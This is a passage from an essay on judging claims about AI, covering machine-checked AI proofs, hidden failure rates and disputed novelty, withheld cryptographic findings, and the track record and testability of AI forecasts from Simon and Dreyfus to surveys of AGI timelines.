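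As of December 2026, the theorem stands, and other mathematicians have already gone further. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on November 20 that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with heavy use of AI, had produced a proof that needs no outside force, again with a Lean version. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize. The prize rules, as Huxiu summarizes them, require publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and international acceptance, so any award will come long after the proof has been checked by software.

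*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), by Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, reports that a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture came from OpenAI on November 24. The conjecture concerns how many edges one must walk along to get from any corner of a many-dimensional polyhedron to any other. It said that some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of faces always bounds this distance. A single polyhedron could not refute this, because some polynomial is always large enough to cover it. A disproof needs an infinite family of polyhedra whose distances outgrow every polynomial, and a proof that no shorter paths exist. Lean accepted OpenAI's proof, and that check would be just as reliable if OpenAI had published nothing about how its system found the argument.

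*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a case in which outsiders had only the code and a four-page note. Alpöge released both the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Huxiu reports that he called the timing terrible and denied any commercial motive. His motive doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, and suspicious readers could run the checkers themselves.

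A human draft proof that appeared on the same day was far easier to read than Alpöge's code but far harder to check. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. Torres notes that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

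### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof checker provides no evidence about how much people helped, which system did the work, how often it failed or what the work cost. OpenAI volunteered much of this information for the Navier–Stokes proof. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, gave them an earlier result on a related set of equations, and passed useful ideas between groups. This account is fuller than most companies give, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the proof.

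Others could not repeat the work either, because OpenAI had not released or named the model. The model was also still in training, and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version partway through, so even OpenAI could not credit the proof to one fixed system. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. Any cost estimate depends on what it includes. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, more than twice the number it used for Navier–Stokes alone, and the larger total still leaves out the cost of training the model.

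Human help can also reach a system in less visible ways. Both OpenAI's agents and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. Buckmaster had also been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for most of a year. He says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions and "did not get an answer" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw his work before he released it, and that its proof differs significantly from his. It also says that de-identified data from his use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Checking the Lean file cannot settle this dispute.

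Of the details a lab can withhold, the failure rate is the easiest to hide. Suppose Larkfield and a rival each publish 20 correct proofs, but Larkfield made 1,000 attempts and the rival made 25. The published lists look the same, and a proof checker would pass every proof on both, but Larkfield's success rate is 2% and the rival's is 80%. If each attempt costs $1,000, Larkfield spent $50,000 per proof and the rival spent $1,250. Someone with a new problem of similar difficulty and money for one attempt should choose the rival.

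Larkfield's system could still be very useful in mathematics, because a proof checker can easily filter out the 980 failures. Medicine and law have no such checker, so a system that was right 2% of the time would do more harm than good there. A list of correct proofs is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do work that can't be checked mechanically.

"Attempt" also needs a definition. Larkfield might have tried 1,000 problems once each, or 20 problems 50 times each. In the second case, it solved every problem it tried. Most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt, which shows how little steering those successes needed but not how many other prompts failed. Even the Navier–Stokes effort, which began with all the open Millennium problems, doesn't give a clean success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising. To make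 its success rate credible, a company could publish its list of problems and a limit on attempts before starting, then report every outcome.

### Proofs that turned out not to be new

A result is new only if nobody has written it down before. A literature search can refute a claim of novelty by finding one old paper, but it can't completely confirm the claim. AI researchers and their admirers have been confidently wrong about novelty for sixty years.

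In the late 1950s Herbert Gelernter of IBM built a program that proved theorems in school geometry. It worked backwards from the theorem to simpler goals, and used a diagram to discard goals that were plainly false. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, reviewing a book that described the program, praised it for a new proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, and wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for two thousand years. Textbooks usually prove the theorem by drawing an extra line, which the program's proof did not need. The proof takes a triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC, and compares it with itself read in the other order, as ACB. The sides match, so the two readings are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

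In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the proof went back to Pappus, who lived in Alexandria around 300 AD, which Ashby should have checked. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in 1968 with a long memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", accusing Dreyfus of misjudging the programs he attacked. Dreyfus's correction refutes Ashby's claim about the history of mathematics, but not the claim that Gelernter's program could find a neat proof by itself. If the program worked from the axioms and had no copy of Pappus, it did find the proof.

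In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions.

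Ashby and Weil were both corrected without anyone finding an error in the mathematics. But Gelernter's program had produced its proof, while GPT-5 had looked up its solutions. That search was useful, but it was not the achievement Weil had announced. The distinction is harder to draw for today's models, because a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it. Ruling this out would require searching the training data, which outsiders can rarely do.

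### The withheld cryptographic findings

In all these cases the result was public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings without publishing either the method or the result. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They had told the US government first, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

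Readers have some evidence besides the companies' word. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency has experts who can judge such a claim, and its reputation would suffer if the claim proved false. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do if the weakness were invented.

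The agency's statement makes it much more likely that a real weakness exists. It is less clear how independent that statement is, because the US government briefed the agency after hearing from the companies. If British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves, their agreement is strong evidence. If they mainly accepted an American assessment, the two governments' statements amount to one check. The agency can also judge whether the weakness is "new" only against what it knows, and intelligence services elsewhere do not publish their discoveries.

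Outsiders cannot tell from the confirmation how serious the weakness is. Cryptographers call an attack a weakness if it is faster than trying every possible key, even if it would still take longer than the age of the universe. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which rules out one of the worst possibilities. But a bank's security engineer still cannot tell whether her own system is affected, so she has to wait or replace everything that might be. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did.

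The companies could provide better evidence without publishing an attack. Outsiders could generate a new secret key and ask the companies to recover it, a test similar to Cole's blackboard demonstration. But this would work only if the attack were fast enough to run, and it would reveal which algorithm was weak. A safer option is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a full written description, a short string that reveals nothing about the text but would not match if any word were changed. The fingerprint would not show that the description was correct, but it could later help establish who found the weakness first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If someone else publishes the same weakness in 2028, the companies could release their text to show that they had already found it.

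## What makes a prediction testable

Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have for their cryptographic findings. For a prediction, nobody has the evidence yet, so the forecaster can only word it in a way that others will be able to check later.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. This includes claims about when something will happen, conditional claims (for example, that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment) and claims that something is impossible.

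### The parts of a testable prediction

A prediction is easy to test if it specifies an event, a deadline, a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and the person or procedure that will apply the rule.

A bet from 1968 had all four parts. David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, in a friendly game. McCarthy predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and they bet £500 on whether one would do so in a tournament match, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The rules of chess left a judge almost nothing to decide. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating a program called CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

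A forecaster can also state a probability. An even-money bet suggests one, since it makes financial sense only if the bettor puts the chance above 50%. But one miss is weak evidence against a stated probability. If McCarthy had given the program a 60% chance, Levy's win would not have been very surprising, and checking whether McCarthy's probabilities were accurate would have required many of his forecasts.

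### Simon's four forecasts

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had machines that think, learn and create. The talk was joint work with Allen Newell and appeared in print early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". They included one that learned to tell two printed characters apart and one that found proofs in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk.

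He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or qualitative statements about the programs' characteristics. He set November 1967 as the deadline for all four, but gave no probabilities and named no one to judge the results.

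The chess forecast was the clearest, because the chess world already had a way of deciding who was champion. It was wrong, since no computer was close to beating the champion in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, defeating Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The title was not at stake, and no computer has ever been allowed to play for it, so Simon's exception for the rules technically still applies. Simon did not use this excuse. In Stewart's *Omni Interview* (1994), he admitted that he was "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years instead of 10. The revised forecast was accurate, as Deep Blue won three years after the interview.

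The theorem forecast was less clear, because Simon did not define "important" or "discover". In 1994 he counted it as fulfilled by 1967, but he did not tell Stewart which theorem he had in mind. The known programs of the period offer little support for his claim. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic, but none was new. The forecast came true later, though the date depends on how those two words are defined. Some people would choose 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. After OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it would be hard to argue that the forecast was still unfulfilled.

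Simon's forecast about music can't be judged true or false. He had told the 1957 audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, the forecast was nearly true when he made it. He later tested it by playing two of the Illinois pieces to several professional musicians without telling them a computer had composed them. They found the music interesting, and he declared the forecast fulfilled. Hiding the composer was a good idea, but Simon chose the listeners, they were musicians rather than critics, and "interesting" is weaker than "considerable aesthetic value". When Stewart suggested that the verdict was pretty subjective, Simon asked, "So what's subjective?" He would have had a better answer if he had named ten critics in 1957 and promised to mix the computer's pieces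 with new human ones.

Someone could have graded the psychology forecast by counting theories in the main journals, though people would have argued over what counted as "qualitative statements." The forecast was almost certainly wrong for 1967. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder favored the new approach. As late as 1969 the center ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. But many theories that describe thinking as computation are not programs, so even this later acceptance may not meet Simon's criterion.

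Simon therefore counted three successes out of four, while a stricter grader would count three misses and one forecast that nobody can grade. If he had given each forecast an 80% chance and the forecasts were independent, the probability of at least three successes would have been about 82%, so by his own count he did roughly as well as he should have expected. The probability of missing all three gradable forecasts would have been 0.2³, or 0.8%. The forecasts were not independent, because they all relied on the same guess about how fast research would go, but the gap between these probabilities shows how much the missing criteria matter. Simon never changed his mind, and in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

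### The difference between wrong and late

A forecast with a deadline makes two claims, that something will happen and that it will happen by a certain date. Simon's chess forecast missed its 1967 deadline, but the event it predicted happened in 1997. Only then was it fair to call the forecast late. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Anyone who said that year that Simon was merely late was making a new forecast that a computer would eventually win, with no deadline.

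How much it matters that a prediction comes true late depends on how people use the forecast. Simon thought a factor of four was a small error. If the chief executive of Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier sections, is wrong by the same factor, AGI will take eight years instead of two, and investors who planned for two may be bankrupt by then. But a philosopher who only wanted to know whether a machine could *ever* play championship chess would have been much better off trusting Simon than the people who said never.

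Simon's excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which did not come. This may be true, but he had not made the forecast conditional on that increase. Gobet adds in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Deep Blue's victory both pleased and disappointed Simon. He had predicted that a computer would win, but he had expected programs to play well by using rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, and Deep Blue relied mainly on brute force.

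### Dreyfus's audit of the chess programs

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written two years before the deadline, Dreyfus (1965) compared what each chess program had done with what people had written about it.

In 1955 Newell thought it was impossible to predict whether the mechanisms he suggested for chess would work. The next year a group at Los Alamos produced a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon commented, "we can beat a beginner". In 1957 the Bernstein program, written for an IBM computer, played two "passable amateur games" on the full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own program in 1958. They cautioned that they had not finished debugging it and could not say much about its behavior, but elsewhere that year they announced, "We have written a program that plays chess." They also predicted that only "moderate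 extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power needed for the theorem and the music. In October 1960 their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Meanwhile, others were describing chess programs in increasingly flattering terms. At a philosophy conference in 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener said that the machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies until some point in the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said that they were "already capable of a good game". A Russian cyberneticist called Simon's ten-year estimate "conservative".

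Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent while this myth grew. He also accused Simon of adding to it in 1962 with an article about a "program" that found "highly creative" winning combinations. Dreyfus thought the article made the chess forecast seem almost fulfilled, when in his view machines still played badly after nine years and had improved only by moving to a larger board.

### Papert's defence of Simon

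Papert (1968) answered these charges in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he also defended the AI researchers' mathematics. He pointed out that Simon's 1962 article described a written set of rules for people to use in finding checkmates, which Simon called a "program" by analogy, and not a computer program. The rules did lead to the right moves in positions taken from chess books, which was some encouragement for mechanical chess, but they would have been a very small part of a program that could play a whole game. Dreyfus had complained that Simon mentioned the restriction to moves that give check without emphasizing it, but Papert found the restriction stated clearly in four places.

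Simon's group had also acknowledged its difficulties. A report of February 1963, four months after the article, described the play of all three chess programs as mediocre. Dreyfus quoted this report only a few pages after accusing the group of silence. He also left out the sentence that followed his quotation from Wiener, which said that when the machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener was arguing that chess programs were much weaker than checkers programs.

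Papert described how one such story grew. By his account, Marvin Minsky found the famous proof about isosceles triangles in 1956 by working through a set of rules by hand, before anyone had programmed them. As people retold the story, they first said that a program had generated a new proof, and then that a computer had invented one.

Papert wins the argument about honesty fairly easily. His quotations are fuller than Dreyfus's, and the 1963 report is hard to reconcile with a cover-up. But Simon's honesty does not make his date right, and Dreyfus was still right that the programs were nowhere near the world championship in 1965. Papert argued that the early programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, and that nobody had put much effort into them. This was reasonable, and it suggested that a carefully debugged program would do much better. One soon did, but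 the improvement was not enough for Papert's next forecast to come true. He later joined McCarthy's side of the bet against Levy and lost.

### Forecasts with short deadlines

Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, made a forecast that people could check much sooner. In a 1960 article, he and his colleagues wrote that few experts would deny that machines would be proving "interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". Dreyfus called this the first prediction with a time range short enough for events to have already totally discredited it.

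Gelernter's forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years was only partly testable. Three years is a good deadline, because the forecaster and the audience will probably both remember the forecast. But "interesting" has no criterion, and strictly speaking Gelernter was reporting what experts believed machines would do. Dreyfus's verdict that the forecast failed still seems right, because this was not a borderline case. Even Lenat's AM, twelve years after the deadline, could notice patterns in number theory but could not prove them. Machines have since proved interesting theorems in number theory, but they had not done so by 1963.

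Forecasts about print readers were hard to test mainly because the criterion was unclear. In August 1957 one researcher promised that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, then reported an estimate that a "reliable and versatile" reader was five years away. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no versatile reader was in sight. Papert replied in 1968 that one could buy several dozen kinds of reader, and that the real difficulty was making them read more cheaply than human typists. Both could be right, because a machine that reads only neat typescript is a print reader but not a versatile one. With a criterion such as "reads 99% of the words on a random page from this library, at a lower cost than a typist", they would have known which machine they were arguing about.

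### Dreyfus's four areas as forecasts

Dreyfus also made forecasts, though he did not always present them that way. He believed that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack: noticing what matters through a vague awareness of the whole situation, separating the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas by how much each needs these abilities.

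| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation, rigid patterns | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translation of natural language, varied and distorted patterns | Totally intractable |
| III. Simple formal | Checkers, proofs in areas with a mechanical decision procedure, reading a typed page | Programmable, with more progress to come |
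| IV. Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in areas with no such procedure, complex patterns in noise | Possible only to a small extent |

He also wrote that significant developments in areas II and IV would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". This forecast specifies an event but no deadline, and it is hard to test mainly because "significant" is vague.

The first test was in chess. Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, entered a human tournament in January 1967, where it scored half a point in five games and received a provisional rating of 1239. According to the tournament report, reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017), the present programming "makes of the computer a beginner". Later that year, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play the program. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*.

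An AI newsletter printed the game Dreyfus lost alongside his remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction, and its wording supports him. He also called himself a rank amateur, so his defeat was hardly a milestone in chess. His critics have also exaggerated his claim. According to CASTAC, an anthropology blog, he believed that a computer could not beat a human, even a child, which goes well beyond what he wrote in 1965.

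But Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had a problem whether or not Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If it wasn't, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would reach some very high standard, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded when they hoped for ordinary human competence. If it was, his method of finding the limits of what computers could do had already failed once, and nobody could tell where else it would fail. Deep Blue, a digital computer, made this argument unnecessary when it beat the world champion. That was significant by any standard, so Dreyfus's chess forecast was wrong.

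Dreyfus was right about translation for a long time. American agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years, and programs still could not reliably use context to choose among the meanings of a word. Today's language models do this routinely, and they run on digital computers. We can't say exactly when his forecast failed, because he did not set a standard of quality. It has failed if the standard is an ordinary commercial translator, but this is still open to dispute if the standard is Baudelaire, whom Papert mentions as an unfair comparison.

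The forecast about pattern recognition failed too. In the 1960s, programs could recognize hand-printed letters of different sizes, but they relied mostly on features a programmer had chosen. Dreyfus knew of one program that generated and evaluated its own features, but he dismissed it as still rigid enumeration. Deep learning systems now learn their features from examples and recognize faces and handwriting in varied and distorted forms, a task he had placed in the intractable area.

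Dreyfus nevertheless deserves credit. Armstrong and colleagues judge his work very prescient, and they note that by all reasonable measures the AI researchers should have been the more reliable forecasters. His mistake was to turn a good forecast about the next ten or twenty years into a claim about all digital computers. He could have predicted instead that by 1985 no program made of hand-written rules would translate newspaper articles as well as a professional, as judged by editors comparing the translations blind. That prediction would have been specific enough to test, and it would have been correct.

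### Whether "digital computers cannot" is falsifiable

A claim that digital computers cannot do something is falsifiable without a deadline because one counterexample refutes it, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. The mathematician Richard Bellman joked about the risk of making such claims in his attack on Simon's talk, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), which advises would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions."

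The claim stays falsifiable only if its defenders don't change what they mean by "digital computer" or by the task. This matters most for neural networks. Dreyfus quoted the engineer Claude Shannon, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. Its individual components would not perform simple, easily described functions, and it would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. This describes a neural network quite well. A defender of Dreyfus could therefore say that researchers succeeded by building the different sort of computer he asked for and simulating it on a digital one.

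This defence supports part of what Dreyfus said. He was right that the rules and searches of 1965 would not be enough for translation, and that something closer to Shannon's idea would do better. But he also wrote that machines able to handle area II "could not be digital computers". A neural network on an ordinary chip refutes that claim, because it is a program that performs discrete arithmetic steps. Chess refutes it without this argument, because Deep Blue was not a neural network.

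Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could analyze *human* intelligent behavior completely into discrete, determinate operations, and these machines do not refute that claim. A computer that translates well shows that discrete operations can produce good translations, but people may translate differently. Psychologists and neuroscientists would have to test Dreyfus's claim by studying people.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade

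Simon's boldest forecast in 1957 was that machines' abilities would increase until "in a visible future" they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This was a forecast of AGI, decades before the term existed. Unlike the four forecasts on his numbered list, it had no date. No one can say when a visible future has ended, so a reader in 2026 still cannot call the forecast wrong.

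Bellman also objected to the present-tense part of the talk. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he thought it irresponsible to call machines thinking, learning and creative without carefully stating what those words meant. Simon and Newell replied that they were using the words exactly as people use them about humans. This definition doesn't provide a test, because people disagree about which human behavior counts as creative.

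Readers can sometimes extract a testable claim from a vague one. The philosopher John Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that AI is impossible. From his argument, Armstrong and colleagues extract the weaker prediction that advanced AI systems will have trouble with self-reference, which an experiment could check. They warn that the original author may reject the new version, and that the aim is to find the most reasonable reading, not the one that is easiest to mock. Extraction works less well for a phrase like "a visible future". A reader could replace it with "by 2000", but the reader would have chosen that date, so missing it wouldn't show that the original prediction was wrong.

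Minsky's most notorious forecast is clearly worded, but he said that *Life* magazine had misquoted him. In November 1970, the magazine quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. This is more specific than most forecasts of AGI, and it was plainly false by the end of 1978, but it should not count against Minsky without better evidence that he made it.

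Minsky did make similar forecasts. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast is harder to grade than the one in *Life*, because a generation could mean twenty years or thirty-five, and "substantially" could allow for almost any shortfall. By 1982 he was calling the AI problem one of the hardest science had ever undertaken.

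## The long record of dates given for human-level AI

By 2018 people had made around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to a count by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). A few famous misses, such as Simon's and Minsky's, are weak evidence about forecasters in general, so several researchers have collected the predictions and looked for patterns.

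### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known analysis is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged, since there were about as many of one as of the other. He also had to judge what some forecasts meant, since "within thirty years" might mean a date thirty years away or a range with its midpoint fifteen years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could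 put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was a wait of 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The waits in the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of dates. They had expected this because people learn good judgment from quick feedback, which AGI forecasters don't get. They also discussed a less flattering explanation, that predicting a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during that researcher's career.

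### The error in the spreadsheet

Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster had arrived at the date, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper.

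"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's intuition, either the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, was among the non-experts, and Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article that Minsky disowned, was among the experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. This overlap alone would make the groups look alike, though the repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data.

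Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding rested on a mistake. By then it had circulated for four years, and Armstrong and colleagues had repeated it in 2014. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters:

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted a wait of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
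| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except "others" still favored 10 to 25 years. That is a generous reading for the AI researchers, because almost as many of them expected to wait more than 75 years as 10 to 25. AI Impacts also removed duplicates and surveys that had each counted as one prediction, which left 65 predictions. The groups look different among those made since 2000. The median prediction was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions.

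So the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates is no longer supported. Too few of the experts' predicted dates have passed to show whether they are more accurate. Forecasters still disagree widely, with a moderate preference for dates 10 to 25 years away. The argument about missing feedback doesn't depend on the spreadsheet.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Half of those six were ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions will therefore tend to have shorter timelines than the whole set, even if forecasters never change their habits. If the failed ones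 look just like the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later forecasters must have been doing something different from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

### Who publishes a date

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect too many early dates among published predictions. Someone who thinks AGI is ten years away has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is a century away, and will find a publisher more easily. If ten people write books about life in 2050, the ones who expect AGI before then will mention it, and the others may not. The people who compile predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) by 2029, and the original dataset included Kurzweil's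 side of the bet but left out Kapor's.

Surveys should suffer less from this, because the researchers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar people and found that the surveys' median dates were later by less than a decade. But surveys of experts are still biased, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes experts' dates too early by decades.

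The best evidence about early opinion is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in the early 1970s. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, though it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports their answers on when AI would reach the level of an adult human. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty.

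Nearly three-quarters of those who answered therefore expected to wait about fifty years or longer. The median answer pointed to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. That was too early for a machine with an adult's abilities, but a far better guess than the three to eight years in *Life*. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the poll had 63 answers to this question, while the dataset had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The poll offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected AI in thirty-five may have rounded up, but these researchers were clearly not all promising AI within twenty years.

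A distant date can also be convenient for researchers. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como where Michie, McCarthy and others discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. Several claimed it was "too early" to speculate about those effects. Powell argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by concern about funding.

### The Maes–Garreau hypothesis

Some people also suspect that fear of death influences the dates forecasters give. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared the predicted dates with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, and they matched. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law after her and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a wonderful technology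 will arrive at the last moment when they could still benefit from it.

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives, using the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and the thirty years after the expected death, so 22% is weak support for a general rule.

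The hypothesis also implies that older people should predict shorter waits. If forecasters expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of twenty. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and predicted wait in the cleaned data, with a correlation of −0.017. Many forecasters do name a date within their own lifetime, but anyone under 60 who says "twenty years" will do so even without considering their own death. Maes may still have been right about her colleagues, who were predicting a technology that would have let them live on.

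### The argument from past failure

People often dismiss a new AGI forecast with an argument like this:

1. Earlier forecasters said human-level AI was about twenty years away.
2. Their forecasts failed.
3. Today's forecasts are of the same kind.
4. So today's forecasts will fail too.

The claim that earlier forecasters said twenty years is only partly true. About a third of the 95 predictions were close to twenty years, and only 17 of the 63 people in Michie's poll chose twenty years or less. The claim fits public statements from the early decades better. AI Impacts found six such statements from before 1980 in its cleaned dataset, and all six gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. People who made public predictions seem to have been bolder than their colleagues.

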